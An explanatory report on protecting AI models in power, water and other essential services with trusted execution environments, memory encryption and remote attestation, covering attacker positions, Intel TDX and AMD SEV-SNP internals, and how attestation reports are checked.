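# Trusted execution environments and hardware attestation for AI in critical infrastructure

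## AI in essential services and who might attack it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Hardware attestation is signed evidence from the processor about what is running in that region. Together they help people run sensitive programs on computers that belong to someone else. In power, water, health care and finance, that program may now be an AI model, and the computer may be a server rented from a cloud provider. Whether governments should require TEEs and attestation for such models depends on what the models do, what an attacker could gain from them, and how close to the server the attacker can get.

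Such services are called critical infrastructure. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, traces the American definition to the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001. The act covers systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The definition depends only on the consequences of losing a system or asset, not on who owns it or how advanced it is. ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical sector of its own, but no president had done so by August 2026, so for now a utility's AI model matters because of the service it supports.

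### Office work, advice and control

An AI model's job limits the harm an attacker can do through it. Much of AI's work in essential services is office work and analysis. At Duke Energy, a large US utility, engineers use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for interconnection studies, which work out how a new power station would affect the grid. Amazon Web Services, which supplies the agents, claims they cut about two weeks of data preparation to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Conventional software still simulates the physics, and engineers make the final decisions. If someone corrupted such a study, the engineers would usually have time to catch the error before anyone built anything.

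Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a machine-learning tool in its control room, Quartz Solar, to predict the output of the country's solar panels up to 36 hours ahead. The tool updates its forecast every minute using satellite images and weather data. *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*, published by NESO, explains that staff use the forecast to decide how much reserve to hold, meaning spare capacity that can cover a shortfall. Staff still make the decision, but they rely on a forecast that none of them could work out by hand. The tool's non-profit developer, Open Climate Fix, reports that it has halved forecasting errors and saves NESO £30 million a year, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025).

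In the third kind of use, the software controls equipment directly. K-water, South Korea's public water company, runs treatment plants in which algorithms analyse sensor readings every one to five minutes and set valve openings and chemical doses, including chlorine. Previously, according to Shin (2025) in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, an operator chose the dose from laboratory tests and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the Blue Dot Network, an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the first such plant, at Hwaseong, has operated since 2022 and adjusts to muddy water after heavy rain without manual intervention. Shin counts 43 plants nationwide. The case study gives only projected savings for those 43, so it is not clear how many already run every process automatically.

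K-water uses small predictive models of a kind that statisticians have used for years. This fits a wider pattern described by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, in which predictive models are used close to the equipment and language models are used in the business offices. The difference matters for hardware protection because a small predictive model can run on an ordinary processor, while a large language model needs specialised AI chips.

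### A grid operator on rented servers

In a hypothetical example, a grid operator runs an AI system on servers rented from a cloud provider. The system uses meter readings, weather forecasts and the condition of lines and power stations to forecast load, the total demand for electricity, over the coming hours and days. It then suggests a dispatch, meaning which power stations should run, at what output, and with how much reserve. Control-room staff can type questions about the suggestion, but they issue the orders themselves, so the system only advises.

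Each part of the example has a counterpart in practice. ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, has forecast load with neural networks for over 20 years (Zheng, 2025, *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*). Its target for average error is 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer. NextEra, a large US power company, credits AI with $20 million in savings from better dispatch, and *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) puts the money at stake in load forecasts at Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, at up to $100,000 an hour. Santee Cooper has adopted a weather model and other AI tools from Google Cloud (Google Cloud, 2026). A Santee Cooper executive told Utility Dive that a one-degree change in the temperature forecast can shift the power the utility needs by about 100 megawatts (MW), enough for tens of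 thousands of homes.

The use of rented servers is newer. In January 2026 the Midcontinent ISO, another American grid operator, announced a data platform for forecasting and operations analytics on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the American Public Power Association reported. The legally binding security standards of NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, are written for physical equipment in a way that rules out cloud services for the systems they regulate. A NERC project would allow cloud use without requiring it. Until the project succeeds, larger utilities that move the monitoring and operation of the main grid to the cloud risk breaking many of the requirements, according to Alrich's January 2026 commentary *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*. The operator in the example therefore keeps its operational technology, the computers that monitor or control breakers and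 other physical equipment, on its own premises and rents servers only for the forecast and the advice.

### Espionage, tampering and sabotage

The operator has several things to protect on those servers. The grid data shows how heavily each line is loaded and where the weak points are. The prompts that control room staff type reveal what concerns them on a given day. Anyone with a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, could privately test inputs until they found some that mislead it. The outputs need to be correct as well as secret, since staff act on them. The service also has to keep running, because a forecast of the evening peak is no use after the peak has passed.

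Espionage is the unauthorised reading of data, prompts or model weights. Tampering is the unauthorised changing of code, weights or data. Sabotage is making the essential service fail or do damage, either by tampering or by stopping the system. Espionage and tampering are actions against a computer, while sabotage is defined by its effect on the people who depend on the service. A spy who copies the grid operator's weights does not affect the forecasts or the power supply, and the operator may never find out. Someone who alters the weights has tampered with them even if staff notice at once and ignore the model's advice, but it is sabotage only if the grid fails or does damage as a result.

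One kind of attack often makes another easier. An attacker who stole a few weeks of dispatch suggestions would learn at which hours the grid has the least reserve, and so when an attack on a substation would do the most harm. CISA and its Australian counterpart warn that centralised operational data can help attackers target physical damage more precisely. Tampering can also serve espionage, since altered software could send an outsider a copy of every prompt while its forecasts stay accurate.

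For an advisory system, the most worrying risk is that tampering leads to sabotage. Suppose an operator has a load of 10,000 MW and an average forecast error of 1.8%, the level ISO New England aims for, or 180 MW. If an attacker lowered the forecast by 100 MW on one cold evening, the change would be well within the usual error, and staff would have little reason to suspect anything. On most evenings the operator would have to buy emergency power, but if there were hardly any reserve, it might have to cut customers off. A single well-timed change would not show up in the averages, as a constant bias would after some weeks. An inquiry might not find it either. According to an expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

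Sabotage does not need espionage or tampering at all. Whoever controls the servers can switch them off.

### Four positions from which to attack

Cloud providers usually rent out virtual machines rather than whole physical ones. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system, and several share one physical server. The hypervisor is the software that creates and runs the virtual machines and allocates memory and processor time to each. The host is the physical server together with the software that controls it, from the firmware up to the hypervisor.

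The trusted computing base of a system is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break its security. On an ordinary rented server, it includes the provider's hypervisor and operating system, so the grid operator has to trust the provider for software that it did not choose and mostly cannot inspect.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, sorts possible attackers into four groups by their position relative to that server. Confidential computing is the industry's name for TEEs combined with attestation, which ANSSI regards as a useful extra layer of defence but not a sufficient one.

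The weakest attacker is another tenant, a customer whose virtual machine runs on the same physical server. Tenants should have access only to their own resources, but they may still pick up information through a side channel, which is a leak through timing, cache use or another by-product of a computation. A flaw in the hypervisor may also let them break out of their virtual machine and gain an administrator's powers.

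A malicious administrator, such as a rogue employee of the cloud provider or one of its partners, has those powers from the start. On an unprotected server, an administrator can change the grid operator's software before it starts and read or overwrite its memory while it runs, which makes all three kinds of harm possible. ANSSI describes protection against this attacker as the core value of the technology.

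An attacker with physical access to the server, such as a data centre technician or a provider that has turned hostile, can read and write the memory chips directly and intercept signals between components. The most sophisticated of these attackers can also extract secret keys from the processor.

The last potential attacker is the chip manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain such as the foundry that makes the chips. Such an attacker may obtain copies of the private keys inside the hardware, on which every later check depends. ANSSI also includes in this group anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier, in practice mostly governments.

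These four positions describe the access an attacker has, and different kinds of attacker can hold the same one. A criminal group that steals an administrator's password has the administrator's access, and a state might reach any of the four. Almost anyone with a credit card can become a tenant, while very few people ever handle a chip maker's keys. The list leaves out an intruder who logs in with a control-room employee's password, because that intruder attacks the application through its normal login. ANSSI states plainly that the technology does nothing for an application with weak passwords.

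### What ordinary encryption leaves exposed

The defences against these attackers rest on a few standard cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so the grid operator can compare hashes to check that the weights on the server are the ones it sent.

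A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A certificate shows whose public key it is, through a signed statement that the key belongs to a certain owner. In a certificate chain, each certificate identifies the owner of the key that signed the one before it, up to a root key that the checker already trusts, such as a chip manufacturer's.

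Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and restore data. It is fast enough for whole disks and busy network connections, and the grid operator in the example uses it for both. The operator's model weights and grid data are encrypted in the provider's storage, as are the meter readings and prompts it sends over the network. Someone who stole a disk or tapped the cable could not read the data.

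Encryption stops protecting the model and its data when the model runs. To make a forecast, the processor multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the grid data, and it cannot do this with the encrypted versions. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, but these take far too much computing time for a large model. So the software decrypts everything first, and the weights, readings, prompts and finished advice all sit unencrypted in the server's memory. A continuous forecasting service would normally keep its weights in memory for as long as it runs, along with the keys it needs to decrypt new data. ANSSI points out that a cloud provider can read the memory of the virtual machines on its servers without any restriction, however well the customer has encrypted the disk and the connection.

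Encryption is also vulnerable to tampering here. The grid operator has to send the virtual machine a key before it can decrypt anything. If an administrator has replaced the software inside with a version that leaks the key, the attacker gets it even though the connection is secure.

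## Isolation: keeping the machine's operator out of memory

Since a model has to work on decrypted weights and data, the remaining option is to decrypt them inside a TEE, where the host cannot read them. *Confidential Computing*, a 2025 survey by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, lists three requirements for every such design. Outsiders must be unable to read the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code.

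The list does not include secrecy of the code. ANSSI explains that the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from, so the host can read whatever the customer first loads. If the grid operator wants to keep its weights secret, it has to send them encrypted and provide the key later. ANSSI's paper also considers only TEEs with remote attestation, which a distant party can check. Without it, a customer could not tell a protected server from an ordinary one.

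### Five protections that are not the same thing

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, or equivalent firmware, that stores keys and records hashes of the software a computer loads as it starts. It can sign this record so that a remote party can check how the machine booted. But the forecasting program runs outside the TPM, which does not protect the program's memory.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that holds cryptographic keys and does the signing and decrypting itself, so the keys never leave it. Some HSMs can prove to a remote party that a key was generated inside them. An HSM protects only keys and a few operations that use them, so if it decrypts model weights and passes them to a normal server, the weights are in that server's memory like any other data.

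Arm TrustZone, common in smartphones, divides a processor into a normal world for apps and a secure world for small trusted programs, such as the one that matches fingerprints. It is a TEE in the broad sense, but ANSSI leaves it out because TrustZone does not itself provide remote attestation.

An air gap, the absence of any network connection, keeps out intruders who attack over the internet but not a technician standing next to the machine. A distant party can check it only by sending an inspector, and a customer who reaches a rented server over the network cannot use one.

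Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, chiefly homomorphic encryption, protect the data even from the processor. Their secrecy is stronger than a TEE's because it depends on mathematics and does not require the customer to trust a chip maker. The encryption alone does not show that the server ran the right calculation, so a customer who wants to check that needs a separate cryptographic proof. Even without that proof, these methods take too much computing time for a large model, while a TEE runs at close to normal speed.

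### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

TEEs for servers come in two sizes. The smaller, an enclave, protects part of one application. In Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the best-known example, the developer splits a program into a sensitive part, which runs in encrypted memory, and a part that handles the operating system, files and network. Data passes between the two through narrow, checked channels. The operating system stays outside the trusted computing base, which leaves much less code to review.

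Developers have to rebuild existing programs to split them between the enclave and the rest of the system. Many instead use frameworks that run a whole application inside the enclave, but ANSSI notes that this cancels the benefit of a small trusted computing base. Enclaves are also slow for programs that need a lot of memory, and they lack support for graphics processors and other specialised hardware.

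A confidential virtual machine protects everything inside it, including the operating system, from the host. AMD introduced this approach with Secure Encrypted Virtualization, whose current version is SEV-SNP. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm with its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Applications run without changes to their source code, so the grid operator, whose forecasting model depends on a stack of ordinary data-processing software, would almost certainly choose this form.

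Protecting a whole virtual machine enlarges the trusted computing base. A flaw in the operating system inside the virtual machine or in the manufacturer's own software can now expose the model. TDX relies on the TDX module, an Intel program that manages the protected machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module. Much of that code supports moving a running virtual machine from one server to another, which cloud providers do for maintenance.

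| Technology | Unit protected | Trusted computing base | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application | Smallest: processor, Intel firmware, code in the enclave | For about a decade; new versions only in server processors |
| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | Larger: processor, Intel firmware, TDX module, the customer's operating system and applications | Intel Xeon from the fourth generation; Microsoft Azure among others |
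| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Larger: processor, firmware of AMD's built-in security processor, the customer's operating system and applications | AMD EPYC since 2021; Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services |
| Arm CCA | Virtual machine | Larger: processor, monitor firmware, the customer's operating system and applications | Depends on the chip; Bertani and colleagues name no cloud service |

The details of CCA vary because Arm designs processors that other companies build. Bertani and colleagues mark its protection against most kinds of memory tampering as "implementation-dependent", so a buyer would have to check the individual chip.

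### One write and one read

Suppose the grid operator's program runs in a confidential virtual machine under TDX, forecasts an evening peak of 9,900 MW, and stores the number in memory.

When the virtual machine started, the hypervisor gave it an identifying number. The TDX module then loaded a temporary encryption key for that memory, under that number, into a table in the memory controller, the part of the processor chip that handles traffic to the memory chips. Intel (2025) states in the module's specification that the hypervisor manages the numbers but has no access to the keys. The key stays in the hardware, and the customer does not hold it either.

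When the program stores its forecast, the value first goes into a cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip, where it remains unencrypted. The processor works out the value's physical address and puts the virtual machine's key number in the address's otherwise unused upper bits. To make room for other data, the cache later sends the value to the memory controller as part of a 64-byte block called a cache line. An encryption engine there looks up the key, encrypts the line and sends it to the memory chips. The controller also sets an ownership bit, which marks the line as private to a confidential virtual machine.

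If the forecast is still in the cache when the program reads it, the program gets it at once, without decryption. Otherwise the controller fetches the encrypted line, checks the ownership bit, decrypts the line with the virtual machine's key and puts the result in the cache. If the bit is wrong, the controller instead returns a fixed pattern and flags the line as "poisoned". If a virtual machine then tries to use the line, it stops, and the TDX module does not let it start again.

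The hypervisor can try to read the same address, but its request carries a different key number. Intel (2026) explains that the controller then returns the fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. SEV-SNP, as AMD (2020) described it at its introduction, lets the hypervisor read the encrypted bytes. On either system, someone who taps the wires between processor and memory can record the encrypted bytes.

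Memory encryption does not cover registers, which hold the data a processor is working on. The hypervisor regularly interrupts a virtual machine to run others, and the first version of AMD's technology, from 2016, left the registers readable at that moment. AMD fixed this in 2017. The TDX module saves the registers' contents to protected memory and overwrites the registers with artificial values before the hypervisor takes over.

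Meter readings arrive through the provider's network equipment, which cannot read private memory, so the virtual machine marks some pages as shared and exchanges data there. The hypervisor can read and change anything in a shared page, so the operator's software has to encrypt its network and disk traffic itself, and should decrypt incoming readings only after copying them into private memory.

Inside the chip, the data is unencrypted, and access rules keep the tenants apart. Those rules do not hide which parts of a cache a program uses or how long it takes to run, and both can serve as side channels.

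### Which page belongs to whom

Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor interfere through the table that translates a virtual machine's page addresses into physical ones. Pages are the blocks in which computers manage memory, usually 4 kilobytes each. On an ordinary server the hypervisor maintains this table because it has to share out the memory.

A malicious hypervisor could use the table to make a virtual machine read old data, without having a key or writing to the protected memory. Suppose the virtual machine stores a forecast of 9,500 MW at its own address A, which the table translates to physical page X. The hypervisor redirects A to another page, Y, and the virtual machine writes its updated forecast of 9,900 MW there. The hypervisor then points A back to X. When the virtual machine next reads A, it gets 9,500 MW, correctly decrypted, and has no sign that anything is wrong.

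AMD's rule for SEV-SNP is that a virtual machine reading a private page "must always read the value it last wrote" or get an error. The processor enforces this with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records the page's owner and, if the owner is a virtual machine, the page's address within that machine. The hypervisor still maintains the ordinary address translation table, but the processor checks translations against the Reverse Map Table before allowing access. It does this for every write on the server and every read that a protected virtual machine makes from its private pages. AMD exempted the hypervisor's reads because encryption already protected the contents.

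The table prevents two addresses from sharing one physical page. AMD added a step called validation to stop the hypervisor from moving one address between two pages, as in the example. When the hypervisor assigns page Y to address A, the processor marks the new entry as not validated, and only the virtual machine can change that mark. The machine's next access to A causes an error. Since the machine's operating system has validated A before, the error indicates that the hypervisor is misbehaving, and the operating system can shut down. The defence therefore depends partly on the customer's operating system, which must never validate the same address twice.

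Under Intel TDX, the Secure Extended Page Table translates a virtual machine's private addresses. The table is stored in memory encrypted with that machine's key, and only the TDX module can edit it. The hypervisor still chooses which physical pages to provide, but only the module can map them to the virtual machine's addresses. Before mapping a page, the module checks a separate ownership table to confirm that the page is free, and checks that the virtual machine's address is not already mapped. If the hypervisor adds a page after the virtual machine has started, the virtual machine must also accept the page before using it.

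On an AMD server, the hypervisor writes the translations and the hardware checks them, while on an Intel server trusted software writes them. Intel's approach leaves less work to the customer's operating system and more to the TDX module. Researchers have found attacks on both. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) attacked AMD's table while the chip was still setting it up, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) corrupted Intel's table through the memory wires.

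### Why the same value encrypts alike

Intel encrypts memory with AES-XTS. AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher, and XTS is a way of applying it that cryptographers designed for disks. It treats each 64-byte cache line as four separate blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, the engine computes

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plain data, C is the ciphertext (the encrypted version), and E is AES encryption with the secret key. ⊕ means "exclusive or", which combines two strings bit by bit. T, the "tweak", is a number that the engine derives from the block's address and another secret key, so the same value gives different ciphertexts at different addresses. But the formula doesn't depend on time, so for a given key the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

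A toy version with single digits shows the effect. Addition that keeps only the last digit stands in for ⊕, so 6 + 7 gives 3. The secret key scrambles the digits, turning 6 into 1, 7 into 4 and 9 into 6. Address A has the tweak 4 and address B the tweak 7. Suppose the grid operator's program uses address A to store the number of power stations on standby, which is 2. The engine adds the tweak to get 6, scrambles that to 1, and adds the tweak again to get 5. If the program updates the number every five minutes, the memory holds the following.

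| Time | Address | Stations on standby | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | A | 2 | 5 |
| 18:05 | A | 2 | 5 |
| 18:10 | A | 3 | 8 |
| 18:15 | A | 2 | 5 |
| 18:15 | B | 2 | 3 |

Someone who sees only the ciphertexts at A can tell that the number changed at 18:10 and changed back at 18:15. If they learn from another source that two stations were on standby at 18:00, they know what a 5 at A means until the virtual machine gets a new key. They still can't interpret the 3 at B, because they would have to learn what the ciphertexts mean at each address separately.

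Intel acknowledges that an attacker can build such a dictionary for every block. How much it reveals depends on the data. A 16-byte block can take 2<sup>128</sup> values, so a block full of varied measurements may never repeat, but one that holds a yes-or-no flag and some padding has only two possible contents. The attacker also needs to see the same place in memory more than once. AES-XTS works well against a thief who pulls out the memory chips, because the thief gets only a single snapshot. Weights that the program loads once and never changes likewise reveal little, while values it keeps rewriting are more exposed. Attackers have recovered secrets in this way from AMD's confidential virtual machines, which used a closely related cipher mode.

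Software can make the dictionary larger by mixing random bits into sensitive values. Intel points out that the program would have to add new random bits at every write and use extra memory to store them. The hardware could do the same for all data, but every block would then need the same extra work and memory.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

The loose term "protected memory" covers three separate guarantees. Confidentiality means that an attacker cannot read the stored forecast. Integrity means that an attacker cannot replace it with something the virtual machine never wrote there. Freshness means that the virtual machine reads the latest version, so an attacker cannot restore the 9,500 MW figure stored in the same location an hour ago.

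Encryption alone protects the confidentiality of memory, but not its integrity or freshness. An attacker who overwrites an encrypted block without knowing the key cannot choose what it will decrypt to, but the program may still use the result, which is usually random-looking data. Freshness is harder to protect, because an old ciphertext was validly encrypted and still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line remains and is still readable.

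TDX has two integrity modes. In logical integrity mode, which De Meulemeester and colleagues give as the default, the only check is the ownership bit. If the hypervisor writes to a private line, the controller clears the bit, and the virtual machine gets an error at its next read. On some newer platforms, the controller discards the hypervisor's write instead. The bit shows that the last write through the controller came from the protected side. The bit is not computed from the data, so someone who writes directly to the memory chips can alter the data without changing the bit.

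Cryptographic integrity mode adds a message authentication code, a short checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute. The controller calculates a 28-bit code from the encrypted line, its address and the ownership bit, stores it beside the line and checks it at each read. A random change has about one chance in 268 million of passing. The code takes up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct accidental errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable, which matters for a service that has to run through every evening peak.

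Even the stronger mode does not stop someone with access to the hardware from replaying old data. An attacker who recorded an old line and its code can restore both, and they will match. In its summary of the two modes, Intel claims that both provide confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attacks. Against physical attacks, it claims partial confidentiality in both modes and partial integrity only in the cryptographic one, and says that neither protects against replay.

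Chip makers know how to provide freshness. The original SGX kept a counter for each line of protected memory, incremented it at every write and included it in the line's authentication code, so an old copy of the line no longer matched the current count. To stop an attacker from restoring the old counter too, SGX protected the counters with further counters, arranged in a tree. The few values at the top of the tree were stored inside the processor, where an attacker could not reach them.

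The first SGX processors did this for a protected area of at most 128 megabytes. A fairly small language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes, and a large server may have a terabyte of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte line, the counters for a terabyte would fill 128 gigabytes, and the tree above them would take more. If each node of the tree covered eight below it, the tree would need about twelve levels, compared with seven for 128 megabytes. In the worst case, the processor would have to check every level to read one line. Caching the most-used counters would help, but less for programs that read a lot of memory, as an AI model does when it goes through all its weights.

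Intel therefore dropped the counters when it enlarged SGX for servers, a change that ANSSI describes as giving up memory integrity for performance and flexible memory management. TDX and SEV-SNP also lack them. Ownership bits and page tables still keep the hypervisor from restoring old data, but those checks take place inside the processor, so someone who interferes with the memory chips or the wires leading to them can bypass them. In 2020, AMD declared attacks on the memory wires of a running machine out of scope, saying they were very complex and took considerable resources. That was reasonable for a customer worried about a rogue administrator at a keyboard, but it leaves much less protection against a technician with physical access to the server.

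## Attestation: how a machine proves what it is running

Memory encryption and page tables protect the grid operator's model only if the provider starts the virtual machine inside a TEE with the operator's own software in it. Evidence of this has to come from a part of the machine that the provider's administrators cannot change, because an administrator could replace the software with a program that answers queries the same way. Remote attestation produces and checks this evidence, and the operator can withhold the key to its encrypted weights until the check succeeds.

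### A chain of hashes

The evidence starts from the root of trust, the key and code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a computer whose first start-up code sits in read-only memory. That code hashes the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and stores the hash before the bootloader runs. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for an application. A malicious bootloader cannot keep its hash out of the record, because the earlier code has already stored it. Nothing hashes the read-only code, so anyone who relies on the chain has to trust the manufacturer for that code.

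The machine keeps these measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. To extend a register, it computes

new value = hash(old value, hash of component)

where the comma means that it joins the two into one string before hashing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, give this kind of rule for Intel TDX. Each TDX register holds 48 bytes, the output of a hash function called SHA-384.

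A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how a change to one component affects the final value. The register starts at 00. To extend it, the machine multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's hash and keeps the last two digits. The grid operator's virtual machine loads three components: the virtual firmware (its start-up code), the kernel and the forecasting program.

| Component | Original hash | Register | Hash with altered kernel | Register |
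|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Kernel | 26 | 13 | 59 | 46 |
| Forecasting program | 83 | 74 | 83 | 05 |

The forecasting program is the same in both cases, but the final value is 05 instead of 74. The final value also depends on the loading order. If the machine loaded the original program before the original kernel, the register would end at 16.

An attacker might write the altered kernel to report a false hash for the forecasting program, chosen to bring the register back to 74. This is easy in the toy version, since 7 × 46 + 52 = 374, which ends in 74. But SHA-384 has 2<sup>384</sup> possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output.

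The final register value shows that something changed but not what, so the virtual machine also sends a log of the individual hashes. The checker repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result matches the register, the log is complete and in the right order. Any edit to the log would break the match, so the log needs no separate protection.

### Refusing, recording and reporting

People often confuse secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation, which all concern the software a machine starts with. Secure boot checks each component's digital signature and refuses to run code without a valid one. Measured boot records a hash of each component but doesn't block any of them. Remote attestation sends a signed copy of that record to a remote party.

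Suppose an administrator swaps the grid operator's kernel for an older release with a known flaw. The publisher signed that release, so secure boot accepts it unless someone has added it to a list of banned versions. Measured boot also lets it run, but records a different value in the register. The operator learns of the change only through remote attestation, and can then withhold the key.

A customer can also supply AMD's firmware with a signed block containing the expected measurement of a confidential virtual machine, and the firmware will not start the machine if its actual measurement differs (Powell, 2022, *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*). A malicious host could leave the block out, so the customer still has to check that the attestation report contains the hash of the customer's signing key.

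### How much the hash covers

A matching measurement confirms only the components included in it. In TDX, one fixed register holds the hash of the virtual firmware. Four other registers typically record the firmware's configuration, the kernel, the boot settings and events after start-up (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025).

The forecasting program is a file on a disk, and hashing the whole disk at every start would be slow. Linux's dm-verity feature divides the disk into blocks and arranges their hashes in a tree, so the top hash depends on every block. Yang and colleagues build this top hash into the same file as the kernel, and the machine measures that file at start-up. Changing one byte in a program changes the top hash and therefore the register's value. The kernel also checks each block against the tree when reading it.

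AMD's processors compute the launch measurement page by page as the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial memory. Each step hashes the previous value together with the new page and a description of it. But the initial memory typically contains only the virtual firmware. Eisoldt and colleagues consider this insufficient because replacing the operating system would not change the measurement.

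Developers have fixed this by reserving space in the virtual firmware for a table of hashes covering the kernel, the initial disk image and the boot settings. The host, which is the suspected attacker, fills in the table, but it cannot use the table to hide an altered kernel. Entering the altered kernel's true hash changes the launch measurement, and if the host enters the original kernel's hash instead, the virtual firmware detects that the kernel does not match the table.

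Attestation can still miss software that runs on top of the operating system. Many companies package their applications in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. According to Yang and colleagues, Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in TEEs, measures the operating system but not the contents of the container. They have an interest in pointing this out because they are developing a competing system, but their explanation, that container files are large and take a long time to hash, is plausible. A customer who checks only these measurements knows that a trusted Linux kernel is running, but not which forecasting program runs on top of it.

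### Inside an attestation report

The attestation report is the signed statement that the hardware produces. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out every field, and Powell adds the question a customer should ask about most of them. These matter most to the grid operator:

| Field | Content | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Hash of the virtual machine's initial memory | Does it equal the expected value? |
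| Policy | Settings fixed at launch, including the debug flag | Is debugging off? |
| Firmware versions | Security version numbers of the processor's firmware and microcode | Do they include the fixes for known flaws? |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses | Does it contain the right nonce and key? |
| Signature | Covers all the other fields | Does it lead to AMD's root certificate? |

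When the debug flag is on, the hypervisor can have the processor's firmware decrypt the virtual machine's memory. This helps developers find errors, but it would also let a rogue administrator read the weights. The flag is set in the policy, which is a separate field from the launch measurement, so a customer who compared only the measurement could miss it.

A nonce is a random number used only once. Without one, an administrator could save a genuine report from the operator's virtual machine, replace the software and send the old report again. To prevent this, the operator sends a new nonce each time, and the virtual machine has the hardware include it in the report data. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the operator sent the number, but not when the measurements were taken. The launch measurement may be weeks old.

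The report data also ties the report to an encryption key. The virtual machine generates a key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key in the 64-byte field. The operator can then encrypt a secret with that public key and know that only this virtual machine can read it. If the report did not include the key, an administrator could forward a genuine report with their own public key. The virtual machine can hash the nonce and the public key together to fit both into the field.

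On an AMD server, the virtual machine requests the report from the security processor, a separate processor on the same chip. The hypervisor carries the messages but cannot read them or alter them undetected, because the virtual machine and the security processor's firmware encrypt them with a key they have shared since launch. The hypervisor can configure the firmware to fill the signature field with zeros, and the customer must treat such a report as a failed attestation.

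The signing key comes from a secret unique to the chip. AMD certifies that key with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* explains that Amazon uses the chip's own key only on servers dedicated to one customer. On shared servers, the firmware signs with a key that AMD derives from a seed it keeps for each cloud provider, and the signature identifies the provider instead of the chip.

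Intel's process has an extra step. The TDX module first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. An SGX enclave from Intel, called the quoting enclave, then checks the report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel's root certificate, producing what Intel calls a quote. With either manufacturer, the evidence is reliable only if the signing keys stay secret, since anyone who extracted one could forge reports.

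### Who checks, and against which values

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the paper by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334. Its status is informational, so nobody has to comply with it, but NIST and many researchers use its vocabulary. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, here the rented virtual machine and its processor. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending a key. One organisation can play several roles, so the grid operator could run both the verifier and the relying party. If the cloud provider ran the verifier, the operator would again have to trust the provider.

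The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer might ask a university about an applicant's degree. In the passport model, the attester can show the same signed result to several relying parties, but each must decide how old a result it will accept.

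Birkholz and colleagues list both protecting an AI model and controlling a power grid among their use cases. The relying party is a server that holds the model or its key in the first case, and a device attached to dangerous equipment in the second. That device accepts commands only from software that has passed attestation. The operator in the example needs only the model case, because its staff issue the commands. If it let the software control breakers directly, the substation equipment would also need to check attestation results.

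The verifier also needs expected values to compare with the evidence. RFC 9334 calls these reference values, and they generally come from whoever made each component. The chip manufacturer publishes its firmware versions, and the supplier of the virtual firmware has to provide the firmware's hash. The operator has to calculate the value for its own forecasting program. This works best if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file, because a second team can then repeat the calculation. A reference value can also be a range, such as any firmware version from a certain number upwards.

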